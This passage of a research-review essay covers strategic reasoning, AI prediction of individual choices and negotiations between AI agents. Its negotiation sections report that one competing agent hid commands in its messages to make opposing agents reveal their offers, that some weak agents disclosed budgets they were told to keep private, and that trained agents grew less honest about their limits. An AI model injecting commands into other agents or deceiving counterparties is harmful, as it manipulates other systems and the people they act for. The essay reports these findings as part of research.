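In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017), the same researchers tried to find out whether students stop because they can't go further or because they don't expect others to. They taught students how the game works, without telling them how people usually play it, and had them play again against untaught opponents. A student held back only by their beliefs about others would have had no reason to play differently. When students faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated, a large fraction turned out to have been at their limit. Many also took account of how much the opponent stood to gain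 by thinking harder, so neither explanation is enough alone.

Some people may not try to predict an opponent who seems to think more deeply than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) proposed a way to identify players who believe that an opponent may be rational but that they cannot model that opponent. Some of the Tel Aviv students who asked for 20 said they didn't try because they had little chance of asking for exactly one less than the other player, and they preferred the certain money.

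### Earning more by cooperating

In the guessing game, one player's win is another's loss, but reasoning ability can help a whole group when its members can cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) separated people into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. Higher intelligence had a large, lasting effect on cooperation, while agreeableness and conscientiousness had only a temporary effect.

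In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. Each act of cooperation raises the pair's total earnings, so more cooperative groups earn more.

The effect was strongest in games where a player could gain immediately by breaking an arrangement but would lose later. Suppose two players are cooperating, and each copies what the other did in the previous round. If one defects by mistake and then goes back to cooperating, while the other punishes the defection once, the payoffs are:

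| | Player who slips | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Round of the mistake | 50 | 12 |
| Round of the punishment | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 62 | 62 |
| Total without the mistake | 96 | 96 |

The slip gains one player 2 points at first but leaves each player 34 points worse off over the two rounds. Proto and colleagues compare such slips to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. Earlier research had found goal neglect more common in people with lower intelligence scores.

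In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied what happens when players can't make such slips. 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. At the start of each, they chose a complete strategy from a list of ten, and a computer carried it out. Students with higher cognitive ability were no more likely to cooperate, which supports the idea that much of their usual advantage comes from carrying out a strategy without errors.

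The more able students did reason more deeply, however. Gill and Rosokha defined a level-0 player as one who picks a strategy at random, and also asked students what they expected others to choose. Their expectations matter because two students may both decide always to defect, one at level 1 because she expects opponents to choose at random, and the other at level 2 because she expects them to defect. More able students were more likely to be at level 2, and students generally moved from level 1 towards level 2 with experience.

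Knowing how able a partner is can make cooperation harder. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because abler players trusted less able partners less. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, abler players tried to force their preferred outcome, which disrupted coordination when the two outcomes were not very unequal.

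### Why shallow reasoning survives

Natural selection or imitation need not eliminate shallow reasoners, because deeper reasoners don't always earn more. In the 11–20 game, if everyone asks for 20, people who ask for 19 do very well and others copy them. Once 19 is common, 18 does better, and so on. In the basic game's equilibrium, 5 percent of players ask for 20, 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17, 25 percent for 16 and 25 percent for 15. Each of these requests earns exactly 20 on average, so a level-5 player does no better than someone who asks for 20 without thinking.

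If thinking takes effort, the deepest reasoners may disappear. Suppose each step of reasoning takes effort worth half a shekel. The population now balances with 7.5 percent of players at level 0, 15 percent at level 1, 22.5 percent at level 2, 30 percent at level 3 and 25 percent at level 4. Players at each of these levels earn 20 shekels after subtracting the effort, while a level-5 player would earn only 17.5.

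The economist Dale Stahl reached a similar conclusion in an evolutionary model. A player who happens to follow the right fixed strategy does as well as one clever enough to work it out, and better if cleverness uses up resources. Erik Mohlin later found that players who reason less deeply can survive alongside those who reason more deeply under plausible conditions.

In Chicken, for example, if a crash is very bad, a level-1 driver, who expects the other to choose at random, swerves. A level-2 driver expects the other to swerve and goes straight. But a population of only level-2 drivers would keep crashing, and a level-1 driver would do better than any of them.

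Understanding what other people want may be a more reliable advantage. Arthur Robson and Nikolaus Robalino modelled a world in which players keep facing new games. Players who can learn others' preferences do better than those who can't, even if the ability has a small drawback, because they can apply what they have learned to games they have never played. With ten possible outcomes, for example, there are only 45 pairs for another person to rank, but 5,040 ways to place four different outcomes in a two-by-two table. A player who knows how the other person ranks the pairs can work out what that person wants in all of these games, while a player who remembers only which action worked in each game has to learn every new one separately.

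Simulations also suggest that the benefit of extra depth soon shrinks. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues had computer agents compete in four games. Agents that could reason about an opponent's beliefs clearly beat those that couldn't, and agents that could also reason about the opponent's beliefs about them did better still. A third level of reasoning added much less, as it did in the earnings Gill and Prowse simulated.

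### Does more reasoning help language models?

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), language models played rock-paper-scissors against two bots with fixed rules. The first bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats its last one. The second repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one beats. The table shows how many more points each model scored than the bot, and compares ordinary models with models from the same company that reason at length before answering.

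| Model | Lead over first bot | Lead over second bot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 (reasoning) | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| People | 6.3 | 24.7 |

The reasoning model did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. People did better than every model against the second bot. Each model's average is a multiple of a third, which suggests that each model played only three matches. Luck may therefore explain some of the differences.

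The experiment measured earnings but did not measure players' levels of reasoning. These bots didn't predict their opponents, so a player gained by spotting the bot's rule rather than by reasoning about its beliefs. The models are also old, and the newer GPT-5 outscored people in tests by Sohail and colleagues.

Levels of reasoning can also help a language model predict how people behave. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths and selected the mixture of instructions that best matched the Tel Aviv students' choices. In four new games of the same kind, this mixture's prediction errors were 53 to 73 percent smaller than those of GPT-4o without instructions.

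They then applied the same mixture to 1,500 games drawn at random from a collection of 883,320, which included both cooperative and competitive games. Each of 4,500 people played one game. In an average game, the mixture assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's choices as a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

Manning and Horton measured how accurate these predictions were, not how much a player could earn by using them. In the 11–20 game, for example, a player who knew exactly how common each request was, but not what the particular opponent would do, could average 23 shekels in the basic version and 27.4 in the second, compared with about 20 for asking for the maximum.

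## How well can AI models predict one person's choices?

People have some protection in bargaining, called strategic opacity, because others cannot tell exactly what they will accept. Suppose a dealer would sell a car for as little as $7,000. One buyer in five would pay up to $9,000, and the others would pay no more than $7,500. A dealer who knows only these proportions can ask $7,500 and earn $500 from every buyer, or ask $9,000 and earn $2,000 from one buyer in five, an average of $400 per buyer. The dealer therefore asks $7,500, and a buyer who would have paid $9,000 saves $1,500. She would lose that saving if the dealer could identify her.

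Claims that AI can predict people often confuse three abilities. The first is predicting a group's average, such as the share of buyers who would pay $9,000. The second is predicting what a typical person would do in a situation nobody has studied, such as a new kind of auction. The third is predicting how a particular person differs from the average, and only this ability removes strategic opacity. A model can predict averages perfectly without it. Randomly shuffling the model's predictions among the people would leave the predicted average unchanged, but would make the predictions useless for telling one person from another.

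### Predicting choices in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that predicts people's choices in any experiment that can be written as text. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and similar subjects. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these choices and called the result Centaur.

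Centaur gives a probability to each possible next choice, based on the instructions and everything the person has seen and done so far in the session. Binz and colleagues trained it on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. They also tested it on experiments missing from the training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and another offered three options where similar tasks had offered two.

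The table shows the probability that each model typically gave to the choice the person actually made. (The figures are geometric means, worked out from the published scores.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Earlier cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

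Centaur beat the cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also improved on Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data, but in that test it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only 19 percent.

The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person, using some of that person's choices to predict the rest, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. The results therefore don't show whether Centaur would beat a simple model tuned to one person. The training data also contained little information about differences between participants, such as age or personality.

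### Does Centaur rely on shortcuts?

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur follows instructions, using the four tasks on which it predicted people best. In one test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the list of past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

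Centaur's predictions became significantly worse on every task in every altered version, so Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* overstates the result when it reports that Centaur "continued to choose the correct answers". The order to answer J is also an odd test of a predictor. The people in the transcripts never received that order and often pressed other keys, so ignoring it would help anyone trying to guess their next choice.

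In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but without the earlier choices it did worse than they did on some other tasks. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less to someone who only wants to outguess an opponent. The program that beat students in Zhejiang at rock-paper-scissors used no information about them except which moves tended to follow which.

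But a shortcut can miss an important choice. In a task used by Namazova and colleagues, one of two options usually pays, and the better option changes halfway through. Suppose someone picks the first option for 50 rounds and the second for the next 50. A predictor that always expects the person to repeat their last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. Its only error is the switch, which may be the choice an opponent needed to predict.

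When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this task by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like a human in three tasks. The two teams disagree about the one task they both used, which measures how people explore unfamiliar options. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not adjust its exploration to the number of rounds left.

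Centaur's developers did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study, but some of their later work is relevant to the dispute. Binz, Akata and colleagues found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that Centaur's fine-tuning also improved its predictions on new tasks, so the model must have learned more than the quirks of particular experiments.

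*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) then introduced CORE, a model built from a few established principles of memory and learning. CORE has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur, yet it predicted people's choices better in 47 of 62 studies. It was trained on other people's sessions from the same experiments, and some of those experiments may have been new to Centaur. Even so, predicting someone's next move in a familiar kind of task may depend more on a good record of their earlier moves than on a large model. CORE did worst at reproducing findings about language and social judgment, probably because it contains no information about the world outside the experiments.

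### Digital twins and normalised accuracy

A digital twin is an AI model given data about one person and asked to answer questions or make choices as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) created Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the high scores that both projects report. Park's twins predicted people's answers to a large social survey 86 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. The Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7 percent accurate. People repeated their own answers about 81.7 percent of the time, so the twins did about 88 percent as well.

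Normalised accuracy is a predictor's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The adjustment is reasonable, since no predictor can be expected to match answers that people themselves don't repeat. But it doesn't show how well someone could do without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, and 90 percent give the same answer when asked again. Someone who guesses yes for everybody will be right 80 percent of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 89 percent. That is higher than either project's score, even though the guesser has no idea who will answer no.

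In Park's study, twins given only demographic facts about a person scored 74 percent, so the richer information added 12 points.

Adjusting for people's own inconsistency can make a model's predictions look better than they are. Deng, Ye and Candogan's *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether AI twins of 30 people from the Twin-2K-500 data could predict which of 20 products each person would buy at a given price. The people gave the same answer twice 85 percent of the time. Twins that read a person's full survey history were right 56 to 57 percent of the time, which becomes about 67 percent when divided by the 85 percent. A coin toss would be right half the time, which becomes 59 percent after the same adjustment.

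Deng and colleagues raised the twins' accuracy to between 62 and 63 percent by replacing the full history with evidence from seven survey questions about self-control in spending and liking for unusual brands. They also wrote rules for when the twins should use each kind of evidence. Larger models that read the full history did no better. The twins had failed to pick out the relevant parts of the information they were given.

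### Do twins know anything about the individual?

Wang and colleagues tested whether digital twins reflect differences between individuals. They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two groups who had seen different versions of a question. They subtracted each group's average from its members' answers, did the same for the twins, and measured the correlation between the two sets of differences. A high correlation would mean that people who answered above their group's average tended to have twins that answered above the twins' average.

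The median of the 12 correlations was 0.028, and only two were above 0.10. The table shows three of the experiments, with each effect given as the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation between people and twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same outcomes described as gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring (a number shown first influences an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
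| Proportion dominance (proportions outweigh absolute numbers) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins came close to the average effect, but their answers contained almost no information about individuals. The twins best distinguished one person from another in the proportion experiment, although they got the direction of the effect wrong. Even there, the best possible adjustment based on their answers would have removed less than 7 percent of the variation between people.

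These experiments are a hard test because a person's answer to a single trick question is partly chance, so even a close friend might not predict it well. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more favourable case, in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, since a person's party is directly relevant to these answers. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. Fuller descriptions of each person sometimes improved the models' estimates of the group averages and sometimes made them worse.

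Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap with other models. Accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 tasks was between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the twins did no better than a random baseline. Correlations were much higher when Zhang and Ma compared the pattern of answers within one person's questionnaire, but a twin can do well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements most people agree with.

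The twins did improve at predicting answers to personality questions when the researchers gave them closely related answers from the same person. A person's ordinary writing seems less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire for someone after reading that person's social media posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models often gave people with extreme personalities scores near the middle. The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old.

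Background facts add little once a model has seen how someone behaves. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's earlier choices in an experiment, along with details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The effect of these details on predictions ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive and never exceeded 0.02 standard deviations.

### Are the newest models better?

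Current frontier models predict people's answers and choices less accurately than a smaller model trained to do so. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, gave models part of what a person had written or answered and asked them to predict the rest. Across 29 kinds of data, the frontier models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged between 39 and 42 percent accuracy. Chiron, an open model fine-tuned on about a million answers and choices by individuals, averaged 50 percent on people it had not seen before. The questions differ from those in Twin-2K-500, so these figures do not show that the newest models are worse than the earlier twins. The averages also don't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the individual.

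One reason for the gap may be that companies train their models to be helpful and correct, which people often are not. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that this training makes models worse at predicting human choices, and that this effect has grown in newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. For example, when Zhang and Ma tested whether an arbitrary number would influence the twins' estimates of how many African countries there are, Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95 percent of the people it was imitating.

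Chiron's results suggest that this weakness is not permanent. A company with enough records of individual behaviour could train a much better predictor than the assistant it sells to the public.

### When people have a reason to be unpredictable

In all these studies, nobody gained anything by surprising the model, but in a negotiation, people can change the behaviour a prediction depends on. One of the seven questions Deng and colleagues used was whether a person has trouble limiting their spending. A buyer who knew a seller would see her answer would have a reason to say no.

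However, people can be predictable even when they want not to be. The Zhejiang students had money at stake, but their habits still made them predictable over hundreds of similar choices. Strategic opacity is therefore probably weakest against an observer with a long record of a person's choices in similar situations, such as an online shop with years of purchase data. It is probably strongest in a single negotiation over something unfamiliar, where the other side has only a general profile of the person.

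A weak prediction can still affect how people are treated. Suppose a model flags a third of the car buyers as likely to pay $9,000, and 30 percent of the flagged buyers would actually pay that much, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The correlation between the flag and the truth is about 0.18, slightly lower than GPT-5.4 achieved in the party experiment. Asking flagged buyers for $9,000 now earns the dealer $600 on average instead of $500.

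The dealer's average profit across all buyers rises only from $500 to about $533, whereas perfect knowledge would raise it to $800. But if the dealer won't lower the price, 70 percent of the flagged buyers, or nearly a quarter of all buyers, go home without a car that they would have bought for $7,500. Being hard to read doesn't protect these buyers, because the dealer acts on a guess that is usually wrong.

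In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives a reason to protect people from such guesses even when they are accurate. She argues that human identity is never completely settled, because people form it partly in response to how others see them. A model's designers also choose its data, target and measure of success, and different choices would produce a different picture of the same person. On this view, privacy should protect the part of a person that no single calculation can capture, and with it their freedom to become something other than what a profile predicts.

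Hildebrandt wants the people affected by machine learning to be able to understand and challenge how it is used, but does not reject the technology itself. Her argument would apply whether a seller's model is excellent or poor. Strategic opacity, by contrast, lasts only while predictions are poor, unless people can hide their records, choose at random or rely on the law to limit what a seller may do with a prediction.

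## Do stronger AI agents get better deals from weaker ones?

An AI agent that can't predict its opponent can still get a good deal by asking for more, holding out longer or making fewer arithmetic mistakes. A stronger agent's success against a weaker one therefore doesn't show that it could predict its opponent. Most experiments on AI bargaining compare agents of different capability. A few give one agent private information about the other, but this has mostly not helped the agent that receives it.

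### A market run by AI agents

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market where Claude agents did all the trading for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

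Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. The employees took a survey about all four markets before learning which one was real and that their models had differed.

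The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
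| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are large relative to the prices of the goods, which had a median of $12 and a mean of $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The agents chose which deals to make, so the price estimates may partly reflect skill at finding keen customers as well as at haggling. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but most of that gap probably comes from differences in what they sold. For the same item, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of the difference in price.

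Employees didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

That 17 to 11 split is weak evidence either way. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a sample of 28 would usually fall short of that even if two-thirds of all such people preferred Opus. The participants were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, so someone might reasonably prefer the market where they overpaid for something they really wanted.

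The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who traded with colleagues using money from their employer. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Both models also came from the same company. A wider market would include agents from several companies, and its traders might be much less friendly.

### Who creates value, and who captures it?

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In each one, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40).

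Each company supplied a flagship model, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Share of the possible profit created | Negotiations ending in a losing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

In a losing contract, at least one side can expect to lose money. In about four-fifths of the losing contracts that Liang and Xu classified, a buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. For example, a buyer with high demand might order 80 units and assume it will sell them all for $4,800. Because demand varies and unsold units earn nothing, it will sell only about 76 on average, for about $4,560. If it agrees to pay $4,700, it can expect to lose $140.

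Both sides used the same model, so these losses didn't require a stronger opponent. They were concentrated in two models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini made losing contracts in 36.2 percent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one baseline model that does reason at length.

Capability also affected how two models from the same company split the profit. The next table shows the buyer's share when GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini negotiated in each combination of buyer and seller.

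| Seller | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 helped both buyers and sellers, as switching to the stronger model did in Project Deal. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, and held out about 0.4 rounds longer. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage to this willingness to delay.

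Capability was a poorer predictor of which model would gain when the models came from different companies. When the companies' flagship models negotiated with each other, their average shares of the profit were as follows.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max was a poor seller even though it created nearly all the possible profit when it negotiated with itself. Gemini 3 Pro did best in both roles. It often opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the profit, and the other models made softer counteroffers.

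Liang and Xu conclude that the advantage of a more capable model "does not survive across providers". Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because every match between companies paired one flagship with another. It shows that models of roughly similar capability can bargain very differently, but not what happens when one company's best model meets another's weakest.

The agents' instructions mattered more than capability or company. Liang and Xu told each agent how much less a deal would be worth to it with each round of delay. At a patience of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later counts as 90 cents; at 0.4, it counts as 40 cents. In matches between GPT models, buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when they were the more patient side and about 26 percent when the sellers were. A company can therefore improve its agent's terms by telling it to be patient, even if delay is expensive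 for the company.

Even so, the models used their leverage less than game theory predicts and tended towards an even split. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40 percent of the profit, compared with about 13 percent in the theoretical equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 percent, compared with about 91 percent in theory.

### Weak sellers and weak buyers

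A larger capability gap does seem to matter between models from different companies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The table compares matches between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with matches in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies.

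| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Having the weaker model hurt sellers much more than buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The listed price may explain some of this difference, because even a buyer who haggles badly will usually pay no more than that price, while a bad seller can keep giving discounts until it reaches its costs.

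A lower price also cuts the seller's profit by a larger percentage than it cuts the price. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $100, the profit is $20. Lowering the price by 14 percent reduces the profit to $6, a drop of 70 percent.

Many weak buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. Sellers then didn't have to work out the buyer's limit. They based their offers on the stated budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

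*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reported that better models were no better at negotiating, but it compared only four small OpenAI models. When negotiating over a house, the models often settled at or near one side's limit, whereas people usually settled near the middle. This suggests that the models had poor bargaining habits. Because each model negotiated only with itself, the study can't show which of them would have beaten another.

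### Better instructions for the same model

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) held capability constant by running every agent on GPT-4o-mini. People from more than 50 countries competed by writing instructions for an agent, which then negotiated with everyone else's agents over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The competition eventually included 182,812 negotiations, according to Liang and Xu, but the findings below come from an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of them.

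Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got less from their deals, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by employees who gave that instruction.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to another AI. Its messages made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent then offered something worse, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a tactic recommended by the negotiator Chris Voss. Both sides used the same model, so the agent got this information without being more capable than its opponents.

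That result doesn't show how much the access helped, because the agent also haggled persistently. Another agent did almost as well without prompt injection. It planned each negotiation in detail, hid its plan from the other side, and claimed more value than 93 percent of its competitors. It also left opponents satisfied, whereas opponents rated the agent that used prompt injection among the worst 4 percent.

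### What if one agent knows the other's limit?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) came closer to testing access by itself. A buyer and a seller running on the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both made an offer at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

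In some negotiations, one agent knew the other's exact limit, while the other knew only the range that the first agent's limit came from. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed agent will get most of the gains from trade. The table shows how much it actually got.

| Model | Share when only the seller was informed: seller | Share when only the buyer was informed: buyer |
|---|---|---|
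| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The informed agent got less than half of the gains in every case. When both agents knew both limits, they split them much more evenly, with sellers getting 43 to 50 percent.

Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will accept as little as $1.80 and the buyer will pay up to $2.60. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it opens with a bid of $1.30. The seller knows the buyer's limit and could keep asking for almost $2.60. Instead it lowers its price to $2.00, the buyer bids $2.04, and they trade at $2.02. The seller gets 22 cents of the 80 cents between their limits, or about 28 percent.

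Uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations. Informed agents opened less aggressively than they did when both sides were informed, and then conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's ignorance to the commitments in Schelling's examples.

The result resembles that of the number game, but the cause is different. In that game, the AI has no better reply than to concede. An informed agent haggling over rice concedes even though it has several rounds in which to refuse a bad price.

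Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found much the same in a more complicated negotiation. Two agents running on the same model, Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table shows each side's score, from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

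| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's score rose by too much to be chance, though the fall in the seller's score was small enough that it could be chance. The sellers understood the list and referred to it correctly in their reasoning, but they used it to offer buyers what the buyers wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price depended mostly on the first price that either side mentioned.

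Cosentino and colleagues also tried making each agent name something to give up and something to ask for before every offer. This didn't make the agreements more efficient, and informed agents failed to reach a deal more often.

The sale of a folding bike in Project Deal is a small example of the same habit. In an all-Opus market, the buyer's agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on the right bike. The seller's agent asked for about $75 and settled for $65.

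### Why doesn't the knowledge help?

An agent benefits from reading another only if it notices the relevant evidence, forms an accurate belief from it, and chooses the best action given that belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for failures at each step in three openly available models.

In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked its own actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it chose. The probe's estimates were more accurate than those the model gave when asked directly. Such estimates became less reliable when the model had to combine several steps of reasoning, and the model updated its beliefs less well as a game went on.

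The model's larger failure was in choosing how to act. Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B earned only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the probe's estimate would have earned 96 percent of the remaining improvement.

Telling the models what the probe had found changed their choices considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Accurate information about an opponent, even in plain words, was therefore not enough for these models to exploit it.

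Training may remove this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. Its share of the gains rose by 34 to 37 percentage points in that situation. Its share also rose by 10 to 22 points in situations it hadn't trained for, including some where it didn't know the seller's limit. Part of the improvement therefore came from bargaining harder in general. The rest could come from better use of the information or from practice in that situation.

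Training made both buyers and sellers less honest with the other side about their own limits. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average.

### Reading or just bargaining better?

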